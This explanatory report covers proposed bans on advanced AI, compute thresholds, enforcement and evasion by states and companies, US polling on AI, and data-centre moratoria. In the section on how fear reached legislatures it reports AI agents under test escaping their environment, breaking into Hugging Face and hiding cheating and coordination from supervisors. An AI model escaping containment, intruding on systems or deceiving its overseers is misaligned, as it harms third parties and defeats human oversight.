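# Public Backlash Against AI and the Evasion of Laws That Restrict It

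## What a ban on advanced AI would have to control

A ban on advanced AI is a law that forbids people to build, or in some versions to use, AI systems above a stated level of capability or scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and well-known figures, signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The paper defines superintelligence as AI far smarter than humans at every cognitive task. In 2026 legislators introduced bills with similar aims. Many supporters fear that developers will build systems nobody can control; others worry more about weapons, unemployment or the concentration of power. Whether any such law could be enforced depends largely on what developers need to build an advanced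 model, and on which of those inputs a government can see, count and withhold.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and large models have hundreds of billions or trillions of weights. Software sets the weights during training by running huge quantities of text, images and other data through the network and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. Inference is the computation the trained model does to answer a question or carry out a task.

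According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, the stage of training that uses the most computing, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding it for correct answers to mathematics problems. Post-training uses less computing but a lot of human labour. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

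A developer of advanced AI needs chips, electricity to run them, data, skilled researchers and good methods. Data and methods are information, which crosses borders easily, and researchers can emigrate. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that few people can meaningfully advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited them for a secret project might struggle to do it unnoticed.

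Chips are easier to govern. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale training needs thousands of chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a seller can refuse to supply them. Their computing power can be measured. A handful of firms dominate the key steps of production, including designing chips, fabricating them and making the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

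*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that if governments can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are being used for other purposes, they can be confident that no covert and dangerous project is under way. Accounting for nearly all chips is demanding. Barnett observes that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. A secret project needs a certain absolute quantity of chips, even if that is a tiny share of the world's total.

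### Measuring training in FLOP

No one can yet reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, so a law that forbids "dangerous" models is hard to apply in advance. Legislators have used training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, as a stand-in for its capabilities. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes this total from operations per second, which measure hardware speed.

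An Nvidia H100 chip sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in real training. At that rate, 30,000 chips would need a little under 100 days to perform 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), while 16 chips would need about 500 years.

A law can apply a compute threshold to such a total. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more scrutiny to those who exceed a fixed value than to those who do not. Under the European Union's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*), a model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is classed as a model with systemic risk. The European Commission puts the cost of training at that level in the tens of millions. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence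 Act* (2025) notes that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The National Law Review explains that the heaviest Californian duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Neither law forbids anyone to train a model. A developer that exceeds the threshold takes on extra duties, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents in the EU. A ban needs what *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) calls a strict threshold, above which the activity is illegal. That paper compares eight proposals for verifying or restricting AI development internationally. Only four of them, with lead authors Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre, give numbers, and those numbers differ widely.

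| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | What applies above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Presumption of systemic risk, extra duties |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties |
| Scher | 10²² | Approval and monitoring |
| Scher | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ | Prohibition |
| Miotti; Aguirre | 10²⁵ | Licence or monitoring |
| Miotti; Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Prohibition |

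The highest strict threshold is a thousand times the lowest. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute behind frontier systems has doubled about every six months. On that trend, a limit of 10²⁷ would start to restrict the largest runs around 2027. Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ would stop every frontier developer on the day it took effect. It would also rule out new runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴) or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴), two models that anyone can already download. Scher and colleagues defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, and that better methods keep increasing what developers can achieve with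 a given amount of compute.

That second point is a problem for any fixed number. The EU partly addresses it by letting the Commission amend the threshold as the technology changes. A more basic weakness is that governments rely on developers to report their figures honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check, in any of the three jurisdictions it examined, that developers report their compute accurately or disclose every relevant run.

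### Why training is easier to restrict than use

Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a finished copy runs on only a few. Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley organisation whose researchers argue for a halt, so readers may want to discount their view of the danger. The gap in scale does not depend on that view, and the Safety Report's figure for pre-training is in the same range.

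A rule against large training runs therefore has to cover a modest number of very big sites, while a rule against running a model has to cover every small group of chips that could hold a copy. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. By the arithmetic above, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the threshold makes sense as a limit on training. But 16 H100s could well be enough to run a frontier model, and Barnett thinks a catastrophically dangerous model would very likely fit on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor.

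Model weights are also easy to copy, which makes a ban harder to enforce. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable disk. Barnett adds that developers make many copies during normal training, because they spread the model across numerous machines and save it at intervals. He calls verifiable deletion of weights "an unsolved problem". Even a developer that deleted every copy would have no way to prove it to a rival government.

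A ban could hardly rely on deletion once a developer has published a model's weights, because anyone can download an open-weight model. Hosting sites can remove it, which stops many casual users, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds no reliable way to prevent people from using and sharing existing copies. Closed models carry a smaller risk of the same kind because someone could steal their weights. The Safety Report found no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but says current security is unlikely to stop the most capable attackers.

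Barnett and Scher both design their restrictions around training and would let people keep using existing models, because a government that acts before a dangerous model exists has to watch data centres. If it acts afterwards, it also has to look for copies of the model.

This contrast may not stay so sharp. The Safety Report finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing during use (inference), when a model works through a problem at length before it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the compute thresholds now in law don't address inference. Barnett accepts that the line between training and inference depends on how AI is currently built. But he argues that if a model needs a great deal of inference to become dangerous, only large clusters can supply it, and those would already be under watch.

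### Ban, moratorium, licence, slowdown

A ban has no end date, whereas a moratorium, or pause, ends on a set date or when a stated condition is met, though people often use "ban" and "pause" interchangeably. The 2025 statement on superintelligence uses the word "prohibition", but by this definition it asks for a moratorium, because the prohibition would lift once there was broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A moratorium whose condition nobody can meet differs little from a ban in practice. Scher and colleagues expect that the condition in their proposal might take decades to meet.

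A licensing rule allows an activity with permission. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a version in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier systems, and access to the newest chips could depend on taking part. The burden would be narrow, since only a few companies can do frontier training runs, and they do them once or twice a year. One law can combine several kinds of restriction. Scher and colleagues' agreement would license training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and prohibit larger ones.

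A voluntary slowdown is not legally binding, so a company that drops out breaks a promise at most, and companies that never joined have made no commitment. Scher and colleagues describe developers who fear advanced AI and build it anyway as stuck in a collective action problem in which each expects the others to carry on.

### Where a national law stops

Jurisdiction is a state's legal power to make and enforce rules for particular places, people and activities. By default, it covers the state's own territory. If one country bans large training runs, a company across the border may continue them, and the first country has no police there to stop it.

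A state can extend its reach abroad in three main ways. It can control exports, so that foreign developers cannot buy its chips or chip-making machines without a licence. It can bind its own citizens and companies wherever they are, although it usually cannot punish them until they or their assets come home. Or it can set conditions on access to its market, as the EU does. *Article 2* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever that provider is based, as well as foreign providers of AI systems whose output people use in the Union.

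Control over market access gives the EU strong leverage over companies that want European customers, but very little over anyone else. Article 2 also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as well as research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. These exemptions are reasonable in a product law, but they would exclude much of the activity that a law against dangerous training would need to cover, because training happens before the sale and a military project may never sell anything.

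Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The figure is a guess about a gap that keeps changing, but it shows why most serious proposals call for an international agreement.

### Avoidance and violation

A company can sometimes avoid a ban legally, by moving its training to a country without one or by keeping a run just under the threshold. Training above the threshold at home and reporting a false figure violates the law. Whether a move abroad is legal depends on how the ban is drafted. It is lawful if the ban applies only within the country's territory, but may be a crime if the ban also applies to citizens overseas.

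A dangerous model is equally dangerous whether its developer avoided the ban lawfully or violated it. Both routes produce leakage, the share of a restricted activity that moves elsewhere instead of stopping, but they need different remedies. A legislature can close a lawful route by rewriting the law or by persuading other states to adopt it. Governments have to detect and punish violations, and detection depends heavily on monitoring chips.

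### Who could evade a ban

Countries have the most resources for getting around a ban. A state writes its own laws, so one that declines to join an international restriction (a holdout state) violates nothing. A state that joins and then cheats can pay for its own data centres, keep inspectors out of military sites and classify the research. Barnett warns that governments expecting a prohibition might stockpile chips beforehand. Most states, however, lack a domestic source of advanced chips, so they depend on a supply chain that a few other states control.

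Companies have the researchers, the methods, the weights of existing models and the money to buy or rent chips by the tens of thousands. Unlike a state, they can also relocate or reorganise. But they need customers, investors, electricity and a country to incorporate in, and each of those gives some government leverage over them. A frontier training run is also so big that a private firm could not easily hide it without a state's protection.

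Individuals and small groups cannot train a frontier model from scratch at today's costs. But they can download the open weights of a finished model, run it on their own or rented hardware, and modify it, including by removing its safeguards. The Safety Report estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year. On that estimate, when a ban takes effect, individuals may already have models about a year behind the best that the leading companies have built.

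## What the public fears and what it would support

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). In an Economist/YouGov poll in May, over 70% said "too fast", according to Axios' *The AI backlash is growing in Oregon and beyond*.

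People who complain that AI is developing too fast might want safety rules, a slower pace or a complete stop. When pollsters offer milder options alongside a stop, most people don't choose the stop.

### How negative opinion has become

Polls put the share of Americans who think badly of AI at anywhere from about 40% to nearly 60%. Much of the gap probably comes from whether the pollster offers a middle answer. The March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's daily lives. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked whether it was good or bad for society, as reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Majorities gave the negative answer to both questions. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's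 Impact* (2026) and Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), many respondents chose the option that good and harm would balance out. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, many respondents were unsure.

| Survey | Date and sample | Answers available | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, via The Pulse of NH | October 2026, adults | Good or bad for society | 57% |
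| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 2026, 1,397 adults | More good or more harm in daily life | 55% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February to March 2026, 1,330 adult citizens | Positive, negative or equally both, over ten years | 42% |
| Gallup | 2026, adults | More good, more harm or equal | 39% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, via The Straits Times | September 2026, 1,277 adults | Positive, negative or not sure | 39% |

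Public opinion of AI has worsened since 2025, though perhaps less than the word "backlash" implies. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share answering "more harm" rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. It was 53% in the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), practically unchanged after a summer of alarming news about AI agents. Gallup's "more harm" figure rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but it had been 40% in 2023, so the rise looks more like a return to an earlier level.

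Majorities in both parties share these concerns, but the Republican majorities are smaller. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In an Annenberg survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The polls disagree about age. Gallup found the sharpest turn against AI among adults under 30, 47% of whom now see more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The ABC poll also found young people more hostile. But *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that the share more concerned than excited rose with age, from 41% of those under 35 to 73% of those 65 and over. Its respondents came from online panels that people volunteer to join, which may explain some of the difference. Quinnipiac, which dials random phone numbers, found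 hardly any age gap in the share "very concerned".

Many of these opinions rest on little knowledge. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about AI. But familiarity doesn't seem to reassure people. Half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything.

### Which fears are widespread and which are strong

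Job losses are among the harms people most widely expect. Gallup found that 79% of Americans think AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% in 2025. Far fewer fear for their own jobs. In March, 30% of employed people told Quinnipiac they were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, and only 10% were very concerned. Annenberg got a higher figure, 41%, by asking about reduced hours as well as lost jobs.

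About eight in ten adults say protecting workers should be a high priority for the government's AI policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). This is only limited evidence that they would support a ban on training new models, since companies could still replace workers with existing ones.

Concern about electricity bills is mostly tied to data centres. In Quinnipiac's March poll, respondents opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of those opponents, 72% cited electricity costs (a little under half of all adults), 64% water use and 41% noise. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so its figures can't show how many people were objecting to AI itself. A Fox News poll found that 70% of voters opposed a local data centre, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).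 Opposition was lower, at 49%, in Annenberg's poll, which offered a neutral answer that 30% chose. Annenberg also measured how strongly people felt, which is more useful here, and found that 31% of Americans strongly opposed new data centres in their area.

Concern about children is broad too. Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a digest by a consumer group that wants strict regulation, cites a May 2025 survey in which 85% of registered voters were concerned about the effect of chatbots and AI companions on children and teenagers. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, was a partner in that survey. In a February 2026 survey, 86% of parents wanted the law to require chatbots to warn minors before showing them content about violence, self-harm or abuse. These parents are asking for safer products, which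 a legislature could require without regulating frontier training.

Loss of control is closer to the concern behind the proposed bans. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that the government should make it a high priority to keep AI under human control. Few people would say the opposite, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they would give up for it. In September, Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing harm.

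Extinction gives the clearest example of a fear that is wide when pollsters ask gently and narrower when they don't. In September, 73% told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That wording takes in anyone with a nagging doubt. The ABC poll asked people to rate risks, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, fewer than for any other danger:

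| Possible consequence of AI | "High risk" |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The 33% who saw a high risk is close to the 38% who told Quinnipiac they were *very* concerned about human survival, so perhaps a third of Americans hold this fear firmly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk (40% to 24%). The question was about how great the risk is, so extinction's low place in the table doesn't mean that people think it matters less. Someone could reasonably judge extinction unlikely and still consider it the most important risk.

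### What people accept and what they prefer

Support for halting AI development ranges from 68% to 21%, depending on what else people can choose.

The highest figure comes from a September 2026 poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm. It asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe, according to Public Citizen.

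A question of this type measures whether people will accept a proposal when offered no alternative. It is the right design for predicting a referendum or judging whether voting yes would hurt a politician. But some respondents tend to agree with whatever an interviewer proposes, and others may say yes because they want some kind of action. Data for Progress also combined the pause with the permanent ban, so its result can't separate support for one from support for the other.

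The AI Policy Institute asked respondents to choose between two policies or say they weren't sure. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and a ban on systems more powerful than today's, 66% chose the standards and 21% the ban. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% no regulation. The Institute concludes that voters were rejecting the lack of regulation more than they were calling for a ban.

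The result suits the Institute, which favours binding safeguards. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, its sister advocacy group, makes the case for legislation. The poll also slightly favoured standards over a ban, because it described standards that would require companies to build in guardrails that stop AI from being used to make bioweapons or from evading human control. Respondents who believed that description could expect the main benefit of a ban without giving anything up. Much of the disagreement between supporters and opponents of a ban is over whether developers know how to build such guardrails.

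Yet when the Institute asked for simple agreement or disagreement in the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, which is effectively a moratorium. The lack of an alternative answer must explain some of the gap between 82% and 21%, but the thresholds also differ. A voter might be happy for companies to go somewhat beyond today's models and still want them to stop well short of superintelligence.

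The Institute's data-centre questions measure the effect of alternatives more cleanly, because it kept the wording of the ban identical. 57% chose the ban when the alternative was a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but 38% did when the data centre's AI systems had to meet safety and other requirements. The Institute also writes that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails, but those figures appear to come from a question whose only other option was a data centre without guardrails.

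Given four options in Quinnipiac's September survey, 47% of respondents wanted companies to slow down the development of powerful AI, and 30% wanted them to stop until its safety can be evaluated. Another 14% preferred the current pace and 5% a faster one, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian news report on the poll. When a survey offers a range of options, the moderate ones tend to attract people who are undecided.

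| Poll | Choice offered | Share for the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar bill | 68% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop, slow down, same pace or faster | 30% |
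| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban or mandatory standards | 21% |

These numbers are compatible. Roughly two-thirds of Americans would accept a halt, and roughly a fifth to a third would choose it over milder options. Legislatures usually have milder bills to consider, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what legislators will feel pressure to pass.

Most of the questions also describe a moratorium, and support for a permanent ban is less common. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 17% said that "expert-level AI" should never be developed, while 40% wanted development halted until it is proven safe and controllable.

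In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slowed development. But many people already think AI is moving too fast, and they would hardly see slower development as a drawback. Higher prices or the loss of a useful product would test their support more.

### How much AI matters to voters

The best evidence on how much AI mattered to voters in the November 2026 midterm elections is the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed roughly 100,000 of them. About six in ten said AI would do more to hurt society, but only about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor in their vote, according to Boston 25 News' *Inflation, tariffs and a voter revolt* (2026). More than half called government corruption crucial, and slightly fewer said this about the cost of living, according to Boston 25 News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*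 (2026). When voters had to name the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

A quarter of the electorate is a large share for an issue this new. But calling AI crucial doesn't show which policy a voter wants, and some of these voters may have been voting for faster development.

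Data centres seem to matter more. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. Most opponents of a local data centre backed Democrats, and CBS concluded that the opposition had helped Democratic candidates. That conclusion is uncertain, because Democrats are warier of AI to begin with. Most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so for them, at least, party loyalty outweighed the issue.

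Polls therefore probably overstate how much AI will influence people's votes. In January 2024, 76% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that they would prefer a candidate who supports regulating AI, according to Public Citizen. The question was about AI alone, but in an election voters weigh AI alongside every other issue.

Neither party has made AI its issue yet. AP-NORC found that 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more, while 39% trusted neither. A party that took a clear position might benefit, or it might turn AI into another partisan dispute and lose the Republican half of the present majority.

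### China and other countries

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September survey of 2,051 adults, found that Americans wanted AI development slowed but not stopped, and also wanted the United States to develop it faster than China. El Balad reported that in Quinnipiac's September survey, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race to innovate, yet 69% thought it important to keep competing with China. When Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world.

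It is unclear what people would want if China did not slow down. The United States can slow AI development and stay ahead only if China slows too, or if the American lead is large enough to give some of it up. International coordination is the obvious way to resolve this conflict, but it was one of the less popular ideas in the AI Policy Institute's survey, where 55% supported coordinating standards with allies and 26% opposed it. Voters would presumably be less willing to trust an agreement with Beijing.

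People in several other countries are more comfortable with AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, which Stanford University reproduced in its *AI Index Report 2025*, more than 80% of respondents in China said AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with about 40% in the United States. A 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, which did not include China, found that about half of Americans and Italians were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with about one in six South Koreans.

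The Chinese figure warrants caution because Ipsos surveys people there online, and its sample is more urban and educated than the population. Some respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. The question was about products, and a person can enjoy a chatbot while wanting limits on superintelligence. Both surveys are also older than the American polls of 2026. Still, the gap is so wide that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

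If the Chinese public turned against AI, it would have less influence over the law than the American public, because China's leaders do not face competitive national elections. Beijing could still restrict advanced AI for its own reasons, including fear of systems the Communist Party cannot control, but American polls cannot help predict whether it will.

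## How fear has reached legislatures

Americans were uneasy about AI for years before anyone in Congress tried to ban superintelligence. Besides public unease, a bill usually needs an event that makes the problem urgent, credible people who confirm the danger, a draft text, and a politician who expects to gain by sponsoring it. In September 2026 all of these were in place, and legislators in Washington and London proposed bans. None has become law. Limits on data centres, which address more ordinary complaints, have advanced much further.

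### From a scare to a bill

Political scientists call a sudden, unusual event a *focusing event* if it causes harm or shows that worse harm is possible, and if officials and the public learn of it at about the same time. A reactor accident is a typical example. Attention fades quickly, so the groups that benefit most are those that already have a proposal ready. Some people worried about AI have reasoned similarly. *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, an undated forum post, describes frightening behaviour by AI systems as an opportunity to shift public debate, and urges safety advocates to prepare for the next case.

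In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, more than a thousand agents took part in the exercise, and they tried to hide their cheating and coordination from their human supervisors.

The breach only partly fits the definition. It was sudden and strange, and it made loss of control look less hypothetical. But it killed nobody, and most people noticed no effect on their lives. Public opinion of AI barely moved over the summer. The breach seems to have had more influence on legislators and people in the industry. Common Dreams reported that Greg Jensen, chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, thinks governments won't act until AI starts killing people.

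Senator Bernie Sanders cited the breach on 3 September, when he announced a bill to pause advanced AI development and permanently ban superintelligence. He argued that if company leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, society should not let them make it more powerful.

More insiders spoke out after the announcement. The following week Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as Gardels reported in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (2026). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented their bill later that month, current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

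Experts had earlier asked AI laboratories themselves for a halt. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking them to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, for at least six months. The leading laboratories carried on. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence called for a prohibition, which only governments can impose. In 2026 "Pacing the Frontier", a letter with wide support among industry insiders, called on the US government to lead in creating an international regulator that would deliberately slow development. This demand was milder than a ban, which probably made it easier for AI company employees to sign.

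Few legislators have staff who could define superintelligence in law, so advocacy groups can supply ideas and wording. ControlAI, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, joined the coalition behind the 2025 statement. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, took up the coalition's demand in February 2026 and asked the UK to lead the search for an international agreement in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. In September Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence. This sequence is consistent with ControlAI having influenced British legislators, but it doesn't establish that the group wrote any of Sobel's bill.

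Ohio offers stronger evidence that a group supplied wording. Conserve Ohio, which opposes large data centres, is campaigning for an amendment to the state constitution. In November, nine communities approved measures modelled on its proposal, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026).

Sanders and Casar had little chance of passing their bill in a Republican Congress. A sponsor can still use a failed bill to gain attention and establish a position before rivals do, without having to answer for a law's consequences. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates, including the governors of Maryland and California, issued their own AI proposals in the same weeks.

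Street protest has played a smaller part, and protesters have had different aims. Marchers in London protested in November against the risk of extinction from AI. In Warsaw, activists programmed about 30 robots to chant for regulation and the protection of jobs.

That same weekend in November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Common Dreams reported that Sanders and Representative Yassamin Ansari responded the same day by calling again for a pause and a ban. They already had a bill written, so they could immediately cite a new warning in support of it. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang had not proposed that Meta slow down or that the government step in.

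### Whether companies that admit danger feed the backlash

Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*, claims in the title of his September essay that conceding danger raises public anxiety instead of reducing it. The claim holds up well for politicians, since an AI company can hardly dismiss them as alarmists for repeating its chief executive's words. Sanders based his case for a ban on what company leaders had acknowledged, and Ansari asked how many more engineers would have to warn Congress before it acted.

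There is less evidence that these admissions moved the public, since opinion in Quinnipiac's polls stopped worsening after March 2026. Amodei had published a stark warning early that year, so company leaders may have contributed to the earlier decline, but fears about jobs and electricity bills may have contributed too. The September concessions followed the Hugging Face breach, and it would be difficult to separate people's reaction to the breach from their reaction to what executives said about it. Denying the danger after the breach might have reduced trust in the companies even further.

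The fight over data centres did not depend on these admissions. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of it to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

Warnings may also help AI companies raise money. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei's earlier essay, and argues that calling a technology the most consequential in history appeals to investors. The timing doesn't prove that the essay persuaded anyone to invest. But if warnings do attract investment, companies have a reason to keep issuing them even when legislators use them to argue for a ban.

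### Data centres first

New York and Texas, with governors from opposite parties, both halted large data centres within three weeks in the summer of 2026.

New York's legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium in June (French, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul's office thought the bill needed more work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so on 14 July she issued an executive order, effective immediately. The order pauses state environmental permits for data centres that can draw 50 megawatts or more, and Linklaters calls it the first statewide moratorium in the country. Hospitals, research centres and educational facilities are exempt, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). The pause ends when a state agency completes an environmental review, which could take up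 to a year, according to MeriTalk.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators on 3 August to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the state's main grid. No project may go ahead until the audit is finished (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026), developers had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, and about 90% of that was for data centres. The firm expects the audit to focus on projects of at least 75 megawatts. Webb, in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold* (2026), called the order a striking reversal by a Republican up for re-election.

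California's legislature has regulated data centres without halting them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws in September, including one that grew out of a dispute in Imperial County. A developer there had designed a huge data centre to fit existing zoning rules and avoid an environmental review, according to KPBS's *New California law requires environmental analysis before data centers can be built* (2026). After residents objected, county supervisors declared a 45-day moratorium. The district's state senator, Steve Padilla, carried a bill requiring environmental review for new data centres. It passed the Senate 30 to 8 and the Assembly 59 to 11, according to KPBS's *State senator says new data center laws will protect consumers* (2026). Dozens of other Californian cities and counties have proposed or adopted moratoria, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate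 data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026).

On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local data-centre measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Many were narrow, with caps that typically applied above 25 megawatts or pauses as short as 180 days. The headline of the New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) overstates the result, since the article counts at least six localities that voted specifically for a ban. Ohio accounted for 21 of the successful measures, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), so the measures aren't a fair sample of the country.

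| Place | Activity restricted | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | After a state review, expected within a year |
| Texas | New grid connections for data centres | After an audit, with no fixed date |
| Imperial County, California | Data centres | After 45 days |
| One Kansas locality | Data centres using over 100,000 gallons of water a day | After ten years, unless voters lift it sooner |
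| Piqua, Ohio | Data centres within city limits | No end date (a ban) |

Local complaints are easier to turn into law partly because people can connect them to their own lives. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people avoid reminders of death and struggle to engage with information that has no personal reference point. Both tendencies make extinction a difficult subject, whereas electricity bills arrive every month. Jamil Davis, who organised voters in northern Florida, told Capital B, in a story that Mother Jones republished, that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door.

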